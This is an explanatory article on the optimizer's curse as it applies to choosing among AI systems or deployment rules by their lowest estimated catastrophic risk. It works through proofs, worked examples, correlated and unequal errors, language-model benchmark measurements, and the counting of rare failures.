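# The optimizer's curse when choosing the AI policy with the lowest estimated catastrophic risk

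## What it means to choose an AI policy by its estimated risk

The optimizer's curse is that when someone picks an option because it looks best, it tends to turn out worse than estimated. It affects any choice among options whose merits the chooser knows only roughly, such as choosing the way of building or running an AI system that seems least likely to end in catastrophe.

Suppose a developer has three versions of a software agent, A, B and C, and plans to release one. For each version, the safety team estimates the probability that a year of use leads to an outcome the developer has ruled unacceptable. The estimates are 5 in 1,000 for A, 2 in 1,000 for B and 7 in 1,000 for C, so the developer releases B. Suppose also that the true probabilities, which nobody at the company can know, are 3, 5 and 6 in 1,000. The team's estimates were then 2 too high for A, 3 too low for B and 1 too high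 for C. These errors sum to zero, so the team was not optimistic on average. But the developer released just B, which had the lowest estimate only because the team had underestimated its risk.

B's true risk exceeds its estimate by 3 in 1,000, and the average of this gap over many such choices is the *understatement*. B's true risk also exceeds that of A, the safest version available, by 2 in 1,000, and the average of that gap is the *regret*. If the developer has to release one of the versions, only the regret is harmful. If it also has a rule against releasing anything riskier than 4 in 1,000, the understatement is harmful too, because the developer would approve B even though its true risk is above the limit.

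### Two senses of "policy"

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that determines what an AI system does next, given what it has observed. Versions A, B and C are policies in this sense, and one model given two different sets of standing instructions counts as two policies. In government and management, a policy is the rule people follow in training and using a system. A ministry might compare three such policies for a new model: releasing it to the public immediately, restricting it to vetted customers for six months, or withholding it until an outside auditor approves. Each carries some probability of disaster, which the ministry could have estimated.

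The optimizer's curse applies in the same way to a developer choosing among saved copies of a model and a ministry choosing among rules, because both have imperfect risk estimates and pick the option with the lowest estimate. The developer may compare dozens of copies on thousands of test runs each, while the ministry compares a handful of rules largely on judgement. Longer lists and larger errors both make the curse worse, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you* with a simulated ranking of charities. The developer has the longer list but the ministry's estimates probably have larger errors, so neither is obviously better placed.

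### True risk and estimated risk

Catastrophic risk here means the probability that an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable will occur over a stated period or number of runs. The risks of two policies are comparable only if they refer to the same amount of use. For example, if an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the outcome on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it causes the outcome at least once in a million runs is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or about 63%.

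When bad outcomes differ in severity, the natural measure of risk is the sum of their probabilities weighted by severity, $\sum_k p_k s_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$ and $s_k$ is a score for how bad it is. A 1% chance of an accident with a severity score of 1 adds 0.01 to the total, while a 0.01% chance of an accident with a score of 1,000 adds 0.1, ten times as much.

The *true risk* of a policy is the figure that unlimited time, data and analysis would give. Smith and Winkler (2006) use "true value" in this way in *The Optimizer's Curse*, the paper that named the effect. They contrast a $50,000 consulting study with a calculation of the true value that might cost millions, in a passage that Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. A footnote there records Tani's 1978 objection to the word "true", on the grounds that such a value is subjective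 and depends on what the decision maker knows. The objection has some force for catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no past cases to settle the number. It is safer to read "true risk" as the result of a complete inquiry than as a physical property of the policy, though the argument works on either reading.

The *estimated risk* is the figure someone actually obtains. It can come from four kinds of work:

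- Test runs: the developer sets the system many tasks and counts how often it does the dangerous thing.
- Simulated deployment: the developer surrounds the system with imitation users, tools and traffic, as close to real service as it can manage, and counts there.
- Risk models: analysts break the catastrophe into steps, put a probability on each step and combine them.
- Expert judgement: someone asks informed people for a probability outright.

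All four contain *noise*, meaning the part of the figure that would change if the team repeated the work with, for example, different test tasks or experts. An estimate is *unbiased* if the mean of the figures over many repetitions would equal the true risk. Sampling luck is the textbook source of error, but titotal points out that bad assumptions, guesses and arithmetic mistakes expose a ranking to the curse just as well.

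Let $r_i$ be the true risk of policy $i$ and $\hat r_i$ its estimate. The estimates are unbiased if $E[\hat r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_n]=r_i$ for every $i$. The chooser takes the policy $i^*$ with the smallest $\hat r_i$. The understatement is $E[r_{i^*}-\hat r_{i^*}]$ and the regret is $E[r_{i^*}]-\min_i r_i$. (Ben-Haim uses "regret" for the gap between estimate and true value, which is called the understatement here.) Unbiasedness holds for A, B and C when each is named beforehand, but not for whichever policy has the lowest estimate, because the errors help determine which policy that is.

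### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea came from Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, who worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco). AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* reports that Arco had once won everything it bid on at a lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and that the three had the job of preventing a repeat. Their 1971 paper, *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, began with the puzzle of why the industry had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico than a local credit union would have paid, even though the Gulf seemed to hold plenty of oil and gas. That comparison excluded the years before 1950, when land was cheap.

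The three engineers explained that the company with the highest estimate of a tract's value tends to make the highest bid. Even competent companies therefore win the tracts they have overvalued and lose the ones they have undervalued, even when their estimates are right on average across all the tracts they bid for. This is the winner's curse, a term that AAPG Explorer traces to the 1971 article. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later operations-research paper, built a formal model of the hypothesis and found that it held much more generally than the engineers had proposed.

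Thaler (1988) described a classroom version in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins to the students. Very probably, the average bid will fall well short of the jar's value, because people bid cautiously, but the winning bid will still exceed it. So even when estimates are generally cautious, the one selected can be too optimistic.

In an auction, many bidders each estimate the value of one prize, while in decision analysis one chooser estimates the value of many options. It took some years for the link between the two to be made explicit. Smith and Winkler credit two earlier works with noting the effect without naming it. One is a short 1974 note by K. C. Brown on revenue estimates for capital investment projects. The other is a 1984 article by J. R. Harrison and J. G. March, which supplied the term *postdecision surprise* for the difference between a decision's actual and estimated results.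 Smith and Winkler named the effect the optimizer's curse in 2006 and gave it a general treatment. They proved that a chooser who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the best one should expect disappointment, and they recommended correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods. They also argued that their own profession had not properly understood the problem. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2009) has a passage on the curse, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in his explainer *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

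The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently reached the same result in their 2007 paper, *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*. Like Smith and Winkler, they used hierarchical Bayesian models, which treat the options as members of one population and use each estimate to inform the others. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options with unequal uncertainty, while Gelman's team studied many separate situations with two options in each. If the chooser takes the better-looking option in every situation and averages the winning estimates to value the whole plan, the result is systematically too high.

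That second set-up fits AI policies in the machine-learning sense fairly closely. An agent might, in each situation, take the action with the lowest estimated chance of disaster. Averaging those lowest estimates over all situations gives an estimate of the agent's overall risk. This estimate will be too low even if nobody compared the agent with another one, because the policy has already selected the lowest estimate in each situation.

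Gelman also distinguishes between choosing an option and reporting its risk. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else separates the options, picking the one with the lowest estimate is still sensible despite the curse. The mistake is to then report that estimate as the risk of the chosen option.

### Lowest risk instead of highest value

Most of this literature is about choosing the option with the highest estimated value. Selection then favours estimates that are too high, and the true value falls short of the estimate. When the aim is to choose the policy with the lowest risk, selection favours estimates that are too low, and the true risk is higher than the estimate. The mathematics is the same, because if a policy's value is defined as minus its risk, the policy with the lowest estimated risk has the highest estimated value, and an underestimate of its risk is an overestimate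 of its value.

Contracting is a familiar case in which, as with choosing an AI policy by its estimated risk, the lowest estimate is selected. A reader of Gelman's note remembered an example from a 1950s book in which several firms bid for a job and the lowest bidder, having very likely underestimated the cost, loses money on the contract. Gelman replied that this was the winner's curse, which has a similar mathematical structure.

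The direction of the error depends on whether the chooser selects the highest or the lowest estimate. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) considers ranking threats to humanity to find the worst, which favours overestimates. In its simulation of a hundred threats, with errors that typically run to a factor of a hundred in either direction, the top threat's estimate exceeds its true probability by a median factor of about 60,000. That figure depends on assumed distributions, and titotal says it could be off by orders of magnitude, but the direction of the error is much more certain than its size. An analyst who uses the same honest methods throughout will tend to overestimate the danger of the threat ranked worst and underestimate the danger of the policy ranked safest, so the optimizer's curse doesn't support a general claim that people overestimate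 or underestimate catastrophic risks.

### No dishonesty required

When a chosen option turns out worse than estimated, it is natural to suspect that someone deliberately skewed the estimates. Transport economists have debated this explanation at length. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that infrastructure projects persistently cost more and deliver less than their appraisals forecast, and attributed this to deliberate misrepresentation by promoters. Flyvbjerg reasoned that honest mistakes would split more evenly between overestimates and underestimates.

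Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that this inference fails. Honest errors scatter around zero across all proposed projects, but not across the ones that get built, because the planner preferred projects that looked cheap. To illustrate, they took 461 road and rail investments considered for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors, and had a simulated planner pick the hundred projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. With plausible amounts of error, the selected projects showed large cost overruns and benefit shortfalls. The size of the effect is only indicative because they assumed the amount of noise; measuring it would require data that included the outcomes of projects that nobody built.

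They also proved two results that carry over to risk. A stricter selection threshold widens the average gap between estimated and true values, but it is still worthwhile because it improves what is selected. A regulator that lowers the maximum estimated risk it will accept should therefore expect to approve policies that are safer on average but whose estimated risks are further from their true risks.

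Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence that some promoters deceive, but they argue that one cannot tell from an overrun alone whether deception or selection caused it. The same is true of AI. If a released system proves more dangerous than its developer's published estimate, that is weak evidence of bad faith. Even if an audit found every test honest and every method sound, the understatement due to selection would remain. A developer with a motive to shade its figures adds a further bias.

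Road builders eventually find out what a road cost, but developers seldom get that kind of check on an estimate of catastrophic risk. In the example at the start, B has an estimated risk of 2 in 1,000 a year and a true risk of 5 in 1,000. Its chance of getting through the first year without catastrophe is 99.5%, compared with 99.8% if the estimate had been right. The developer will almost certainly see no catastrophe that year in either case, and will learn almost nothing about which number was correct.

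## Why the lowest of several risk estimates is too low on average

A developer will seldom learn from events that its estimate was too low, so the reason to expect this has to come from mathematics. The proof is short and assumes little. The errors can have a distribution of any shape, be larger for some policies than for others, and be shared by several policies.

### The proof

The policy with the lowest true risk is $s$, and that risk is $r_s$. As before, the chooser picks $i^*$, the policy with the lowest estimate. The true risks are fixed, but the estimates would change if the team repeated its work.

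1. The chosen policy has the lowest estimate, so $\hat r_{i^*}\le\hat r_s$ every time.
2. The same inequality holds for the averages. The estimate for $s$ is unbiased, so its average is $r_s$, and therefore $E[\hat r_{i^*}]\le r_s$.
3. No policy is safer than $s$, so $r_s\le r_{i^*}$ whichever policy the chooser picks, and therefore $r_s\le E[r_{i^*}]$.

Together these give

$$E[\hat r_{i^*}]\;\le\; r_s\;\le\; E[r_{i^*}].$$

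The understatement is the distance between the two ends, so it cannot be negative. Ben-Haim uses the same comparisons to prove the corresponding result for the highest of several value estimates. Step 2 also follows from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the smallest of several random numbers is at most the smallest of their averages. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) applies this inequality to decisions that minimise a loss calculated from sample data. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) applies the mirror-image version to the best-performing treatment in a randomised experiment.

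Van Hasselt (2013) proved in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the lowest estimate is exactly right on average only if the truly best option has the lowest estimate with probability one (if several options tie for best, all of them must). So if there is any chance that a riskier policy will look safer than $s$, the average of the lowest estimate is strictly below $r_s$. He cites an experiment by Varma and Simon, who tried a classifier with various settings on an artificial problem where its actual error rate was 50%. The lowest estimated error rate was 41.7%.

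### Regret and the remainder

The proof places $r_s$ between the average estimate and the average true risk of the chosen policy, which splits the understatement in two:

$$\underbrace{E[r_{i^*}-\hat r_{i^*}]}_{\text{understatement}}=\underbrace{E[r_{i^*}]-r_s}_{\text{regret}}+\underbrace{r_s-E[\hat r_{i^*}]}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The regret is how much higher the chosen policy's true risk is than the safest policy's. The remainder is how far the lowest estimate falls below the safest policy's true risk. Neither can be negative, so the regret is never larger than the understatement. For version B in the earlier example, the gap of 3 in 1,000 between true and estimated risk is a regret of 2 in 1,000 plus a remainder of 1 in 1,000.

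Only the averages have a guaranteed sign. On a single occasion, such as the one in that example, the remainder can be negative. For instance, if the team overestimates every policy's risk, the lowest estimate may well be above $r_s$.

Berman and colleagues derive the same identity for online experiments, where a company tries several versions of a web page and keeps the best performer. They call the understatement the "selective" winner's curse and the remainder the "global" one. The regret depends only on which policy the chooser picks. If a safety team adds 2 in 1,000 to all its estimates, the understatement falls by 2 in 1,000, but the regret doesn't change because the ranking is the same. The understatement may then be smaller than the regret, since the adjusted estimates are no longer unbiased. A developer that has corrected its published figures therefore can't infer from their accuracy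 that it has been choosing well.

The remainder is hard to remove by calculation alone. Van Hasselt reports older proofs, by Blumenthal and Cohen and by Dhariyal and colleagues, that for normal errors and many other kinds, no formula has an average equal to the best true value for every possible set of true values. This is because the lowest true risk, as a function of all the true risks, has a kink wherever two policies tie for safest, while any reasonable formula varies smoothly with the data. The result applies to estimating $r_s$ from the data. A developer can still estimate the true risk of the policy it has already chosen by running a fresh test.

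### The size of the gap for equally risky policies

Suppose that $k$ policies all have the same true risk $r$, and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error $\sigma$ (the typical size of an error, measured as a standard deviation). The lowest estimate then averages $r-c_k\sigma$, where

$$c_k=k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx .$$

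Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. The integral is the average of the largest of $k$ standard normal draws, and *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives it in a more general form. By symmetry, the average of the smallest is $-c_k$.

Smith and Winkler tabulated the values for up to ten options, and Ben-Haim reprints those pages. For longer lists, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula $(0.2069\ln\ln k+0.942)^4$, which holds for up to 100 million options. The last column below applies the figures to policies whose true risk is 5% and whose risk estimates have a standard error of 1 percentage point.

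| Equally risky policies | Understatement, in standard errors | Average lowest estimate when the true risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.8% |

If ten policies each had a true risk of 5%, a developer would need about 475 independent test runs per policy to estimate each risk with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The lowest of the ten estimates would be about 3.5% on average. It would be above 5% only if the developer had overestimated all ten risks, which has a probability of one in 1,024.

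The regret in this example is zero, because the ten policies are equally dangerous. But suppose the developer also refuses to release any policy with an estimated risk above 4%. If it tested only one policy, chosen in advance, that policy would pass 16% of the time. The lowest of the ten estimates passes 82% of the time, even though the true risk of every policy is above the limit.

The gap grows slowly with the number of policies. Going from ten policies to a hundred increases it by 63%, and the developer could offset that increase by running about 2.7 times as many tests on each policy, since standard errors fall with the square root of the number of runs. A common approximation, $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, is too high for short lists, giving 2.15 instead of 1.54 for ten policies. Hu and Tang (2026) caution in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it holds only for large $k$.

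Approving only policies whose estimated risk is below a limit makes the approved estimates too low on average, even when there is only one policy to consider. Suppose a policy's true risk is one standard error above the limit. Its estimate is unbiased, but the developer releases the policy only if the estimate falls below the limit. Hu and Tang work out the equivalent case for a proposed change that is accepted only if it seems to be an improvement. Applied to risk, their result means that when such policies are approved, their estimates are too low by an average of 1.53 standard errors. A regulator that sees only approved systems therefore sees a selected group, even if no developer ever compared two policies.

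#### Errors that are not normal

For errors of any kind, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac{k-1}{k}\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard error for policy $i$. Van Hasselt credits this bound to Aven (1985). For ten policies with equal standard errors, it is 3.00 standard errors, about twice the 1.54 for normal errors. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives the best possible limits for two narrower cases, with all its theorems checked in the proof assistant Lean 4. For the same ten policies, the limit is 2.85 standard errors if no two errors are negatively correlated and 2.12 if the errors are independent.

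These limits apply to the average understatement as well as the remainder, because they bound the average of the largest underestimate in the group. On any one occasion, the understatement is the amount by which the team underestimated the chosen policy's risk, which can't exceed that largest underestimate.

The normal figures are therefore a fair guide to the worst case for short lists, but less so for long ones. With a hundred independent estimates, the limit is 7.0 standard errors, while the normal figure is 2.5. Viakhirev and colleagues describe their limits as conservative when there are many options. Errors in estimates of very rare events are far from normal and raise separate problems.

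### When the true risks differ

The same reasoning explains why the understatement is largest when the policies are equally risky. In that case, the policy with the lowest estimate is always the one whose risk the team underestimated most. If the true risks differ, a policy with a smaller underestimate can have the lowest estimate because it really is safer.

Smith and Winkler measured the effect with three options whose true values are equally spaced. Here, the options are policies with true risks of $r$, $r+\Delta$ and $r+2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is measured in standard errors and the estimates' errors are independent and normal. In 2006 they published incorrect figures for expected disappointment, which they replaced in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after Tim Nieman pointed out the mistake. The incorrect figures still appear in places such as Ben-Haim's notes, which reprint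 the original page.

| Separation $\Delta$ | Understatement as published in 2006 | Understatement as corrected in 2007 | Chance of picking the safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

A separation of one standard error removes a little over a third of the understatement on the corrected figures, compared with about three-quarters on the published ones.

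Smith and Winkler say only that their simulation model contained an error. The original simulation probably compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, instead of the true value of the option chosen, and so left out the regret. At a separation of 1.0, the chooser picks the middle policy about 22% of the time and the riskiest about 5% of the time, so the regret is $0.22\times1+0.05\times2$, or about 0.32. Subtracting this from the corrected figure of 0.54 gives 0.22, the published number. The figures for the other separations also match, allowing for rounding and simulation error.

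Unlike the understatement, the regret is zero when the three policies are equally risky. It rises to about a third of a standard error at separations around 0.8, then falls as mistakes become rare. The regret is therefore largest when the differences between policies are roughly as large as the errors in the developer's tests. When the differences are much smaller, a wrong choice adds little risk.

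### Errors that the estimates share

So far the errors have been independent, but a team will often make the same error for every policy it compares. If it runs all of them on the same test tasks and those tasks are unusually easy to handle safely, every estimate will be too low. The same happens if all the estimates rely on one figure for how often users attempt something dangerous, and that figure is too low.

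Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options. Translated into risk, each of two equally risky policies has an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount $d$, with equal probability. There are three simple cases:

- If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too low 75% of the time, and the lowest estimate is too low by $d/2$ on average.
- If both estimates always err in the same direction, the lowest one is too low half the time and too high half the time, so the average gap is zero.
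- If they always err in opposite directions, the lowest estimate is too low by $d$ every time.

Hu and Tang give a model that covers the ground between these cases. Each estimate is the true value plus an error common to all the options and an error of its own. The common error raises or lowers all the estimates equally, so it has no influence on which option wins, and it averages zero. Only the individual errors produce the understatement. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two policies, the individual errors account for a share $1-\rho$ of the variance, so their standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For $k$ equally risky policies with normal errors, the understatement is therefore

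$$c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

For ten policies that each have a true risk of 5% and a standard error of 1 point, the lowest estimate averages 3.5% if the errors are uncorrelated, 3.9% if their correlation is 0.5, and 4.2% if it is 0.75. The bias is proportional to the square root of one minus the correlation, so it shrinks only modestly until the correlation is high. No such simple formula applies when correlations differ from pair to pair, but higher correlations still reduce the bias if the errors are normal. This follows from Slepian's lemma, which *A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors* restates. The lemma implies that the highest and lowest of a group of normal variables are less extreme on average when the variables are more correlated.

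Shared errors reduce the average understatement without making each estimate more accurate. In the example with a correlation of 0.75, each policy's estimate still has a standard error of 1 point. If a team tested all ten policies on the same set of tasks, its lowest estimate would be only slightly too low on average, but if that set was unrepresentative, all ten estimates might be 2 points too low.

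#### Measurements on language models

Nobody has measured this effect for catastrophic risk, because the true figures are unknown. But researchers have measured it for language models' accuracy on test questions. They can score every candidate on a very large set of questions, treat the result as its true accuracy, and compare that with the score of the candidate that does best on a small set. Because selection here favours high scores, the selected score tends to overstate accuracy.

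Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time. The program kept the best-scoring version if it beat the current one, and the researchers checked the true gain on 600 separate questions. About half (40% to 56%) of the variance in the measured gains was shared by all four versions, partly because each gain was measured against the same current instruction. By the square-root formula, this much correlation reduces the overstatement by roughly a quarter to a third.

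They then compared the observed overstatement with their model's prediction, using the first version that each run accepted in its opening round. With 16 selection questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 percentage points, against a prediction of 9.0. With 64 questions it was 3.2 against 3.8, and with 256 it was 0.1 against 1.3. Individual settings could be much further from the prediction. In one setting with 16 questions the overstatement was 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9, and in another it was 12.9 against 7.0. The model predicts the approximate size of the overstatement, but a team could not use it to correct a particular result to within a point or two.

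Viakhirev and colleagues looked at how to divide a fixed testing budget. They took one Qwen model in eight configurations, which differed in the prompt and in how the model sampled its answers, and allowed 64 questions in total. One design scored all eight configurations on the same 64 questions. The other gave each configuration eight questions of its own. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the two designs gave these results, in percentage points:

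| | Same 64 questions for all | Eight separate questions each |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3.1 | 18.9 |
| Regret | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Total overstatement | 3.5 | 21.4 |

Correlation explains only part of this difference. Sharing the questions also gave each configuration eight times as many questions, which alone would shrink the standard errors by a factor of 2.8. A team with a fixed budget gets both benefits, so there is a strong case for using shared tests to reduce the overstatement. Across all the populations and budgets in the study, the median remainder was 4.9 times smaller with shared questions.

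The effect on the regret was less consistent. On another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, the regret was 0.4 points with shared questions and 0.3 with separate ones. Shared tests also don't guarantee positively correlated errors. The researchers examined nine populations of models and found negatively correlated errors between some pairs of models in one of them. They advise checking the correlation on the data.

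The ARC-Challenge results also show where the normal approximation fails. With eight separate questions per configuration, a normal model predicted a remainder of 13.1 points, but the measured remainder was 8.2, probably because the configurations' true accuracy was already high and no score can exceed 100%. Similarly, an estimated risk cannot fall below zero, and this limit matters a great deal when the true risk is so small that few failures are expected in the tests.

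### Unequal precision favours the least understood policy

In the worked examples so far, all the estimates were equally noisy. When some policies have been tested much less than others, the ranking also becomes unreliable and tends to put the less tested policies first.

Suppose a developer compares an older policy with nine newer ones. The older policy has a true risk of 4% and a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, which would take about 1,500 test runs. The newer policies each have a true risk of 5% and a standard error of 2 percentage points, from about 120 runs each. The older policy is the safest, and its estimate will nearly always be between 3% and 5%. But at least one of the nine newer policies will usually have an estimate below 3%, because their estimates vary widely around 5%.

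The exact probabilities come from an integral. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, a 2022 paper on maximization bias, gives a formula for the average of the highest of several independent estimates with different precisions. The version for the lowest is

$$E[\hat r_{i^*}]=\sum_i\int x\,f_i(x)\prod_{j\ne i}\bigl(1-F_j(x)\bigr)\,dx,$$

where $f_i$ is the density of policy $i$'s estimate and $F_j(x)$ is the probability that policy $j$'s estimate is below $x$. Leaving out the factor $x$ in the integral for policy $i$ gives the probability that policy $i$ has the lowest estimate.

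With normal errors, the developer picks the safest policy about 5% of the time, half as often as it would by choosing at random. The lowest estimate averages about 2%, while the true risk of the chosen policy averages 4.95%. The regret is therefore nearly the full percentage point that separates the two kinds of policy, and the lowest estimate understates the chosen policy's risk by almost 3 points on average. If the developer had tested all ten policies as thoroughly as the first, it would have picked the safest about 67% of the time.

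The developer would also have done better not to consider the nine new policies. Adding them raised the average true risk of its choice from 4% to 4.95% and lowered the average estimate of that risk from 4% to 2%. A safety team that judged its progress by the lowest estimate would conclude that widening the search had halved the risk.

This bias towards noisy estimates depends on the number of policies. With two equally risky policies and normal errors, the chooser picks each half the time, even if one estimate is much noisier than the other, because either estimate is equally likely to be the lower one. With ten equally risky policies, nine estimated precisely and one very noisily, the noisy estimate is almost always either the lowest or the highest, so the chooser picks that policy about half the time instead of one time in ten.

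Risk estimates for different AI policies probably often differ in precision, because an established system has a record of tests and use that a new one lacks. Experts' estimates for an unfamiliar system may even be wrong by orders of magnitude. A team that knows which estimates are noisier can allow for this with Bayesian shrinkage, which moves those estimates further towards the average and can change the ranking. Retesting the leading candidate before choosing also helps, provided the team is willing to drop it if the new result is worse.

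## Why rare outcomes make the error larger

The worked examples mostly use a true risk near 5%, which a few hundred test runs can measure fairly well. A catastrophic failure should be thousands of times rarer. As a risk gets smaller, the typical error in its estimate shrinks more slowly, so the error grows as a fraction of the risk. The error also becomes lopsided, with most estimates too low and a few far too high, and choosing the lowest estimate discards the high ones.

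### Counting failures

The simplest way to estimate a policy's risk is to run it $n$ times and divide the number of failures by $n$. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability $r$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. Dividing by $r$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{1}{r}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{nr}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{nr}}.$$

Relative precision therefore depends on $nr$, the expected number of failures. With 25 expected failures the relative error is about 20%, and with 100 it is about 10%. In the earlier example, 475 runs gave a relative error of 20% for a true risk of 5%. Getting the same relative error takes about 250,000 runs if the true risk is 1 in 10,000, and 25 million if it is 1 in a million.

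Specialists in rare-event simulation usually judge an estimate by its ratio to the true probability, because a small absolute error means little when the probability is itself tiny. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that for direct counting this ratio approaches 1 only if $nr$ grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. If $nr$ instead approaches a number $c$, the estimate is zero with probability $e^{-c}$.

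If a policy fails with probability $r$ per run, a team expects one failure in $1/r$ runs. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond exponential tilting* that with many fewer runs, the estimate is very probably far below the true risk. Suppose the team does only $0.01/r$ runs. About 99% of the time, it sees no failures and estimates the risk as zero. The other 1% of the time, it sees one failure and its estimate is 100 times too high, so the estimate is correct on average even though no single estimate is close.

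### The rule of three

The true risk can be above zero even when a test produces no failures. If the risk per run is $r$, the probability of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$, or about $e^{-nr}$, which falls to 5% when $nr$ is about 3. A risk above $3/n$ would therefore produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So after $n$ runs without a failure, $3/n$ is an upper limit on the risk at 95% confidence. For 10,000 runs, the limit is 3 in 10,000.

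Drug companies use this rule of three for side effects that no trial participant experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use as a regulatory requirement. The guide also notes that the rule can suggest that an unobserved side effect is more common than it really is. The limit depends only on the size of the trial, so even a perfectly safe drug gets a limit of 1 in 100 if 300 people have taken it.

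*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness matters for AI tests too. If the program that checks an agent's transcripts detects only half of the failures, 10,000 runs with no reported failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

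The rule also assumes that the team picked the policy before seeing any results. Suppose 20 policies each have a true risk of exactly 3 in 10,000. Any one of them has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of them does is 64%, so a limit that holds for all 20 at once has to be higher.

### Twenty policies and no observed failures

Now suppose 20 policies each have a true risk of 1 in 10,000 per run, and a developer runs each of them 10,000 times. Each policy fails once on average, and shows no failures with probability $(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or 0.37. The probability that all 20 show at least one failure is $0.63^{20}$, or about 1 in 10,000. So the probability that the lowest estimate is zero is above 99.9%.

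On average, about seven of the policies show no failures, seven show one, and five or six show two or more. The mean of the 20 estimates is still close to the true figure of 1 in 10,000. The developer rejects the policies with one failure, even though their estimates are exactly right. It then has to use other criteria, such as cost or usefulness, to choose among the seven or so with no failures.

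If the developer deploys its choice for a million runs, the policy will fail about 100 times on average, and nearly always between 70 and 130 times. The developer chose it using an estimate that implies no failures. Applying the rule of three would have led the developer to allow for up to 300 failures. That would have been cautious enough here, but only because the true risk happens to be well below the rule's limit.

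There is no regret when all the policies have the same true risk. But suppose ten of the policies have a true risk of 1 in 100,000 and the other ten have a true risk of 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 runs each, about nine of the safer policies and between three and four of the riskier ones show no failures. If the developer picks at random from the policies with no failures, it picks a riskier one about 28% of the time. The average true risk of its choice is 3.5 in 100,000, so a million runs would produce 35 failures on average, compared with 10 for one of the safer policies.

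Unequal testing makes this worse, as it did for more common failures. Suppose policy A has a true risk of 1 in 1,000 and the developer runs it 1,000 times, while policy B has a true risk of 1 in 10,000 and the developer runs it 100,000 times. B will almost certainly show some failures, probably about ten. A will show none 37% of the time, and the developer will then pick A, which is ten times as dangerous, because it was tested a hundred times less than B.

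### Absolute and relative understatement

Rarity can make the optimizer's curse milder or more severe, depending on the scale of measurement. The table shows what happens when a developer runs 20 equally risky policies 10,000 times each and picks the one with the fewest failures.

| True risk per run | Expected failures per policy | Average lowest estimate, per 10,000 runs | Understatement, per 10,000 runs | True risk divided by average lowest estimate |
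|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 944 | 56 | 1.06 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 82 | 18 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | about 9,600 |

In absolute terms, the understatement falls from 56 to 1 per 10,000 runs. It can't exceed the true risk because an estimate can't be below zero, but the ratio of true to estimated risk has no upper limit. In the last row, the lowest estimate is almost always zero, which makes the ratio infinite. The figure of 9,600 is finite only because every policy shows a failure in about one of every 10,000 repetitions of the whole exercise.

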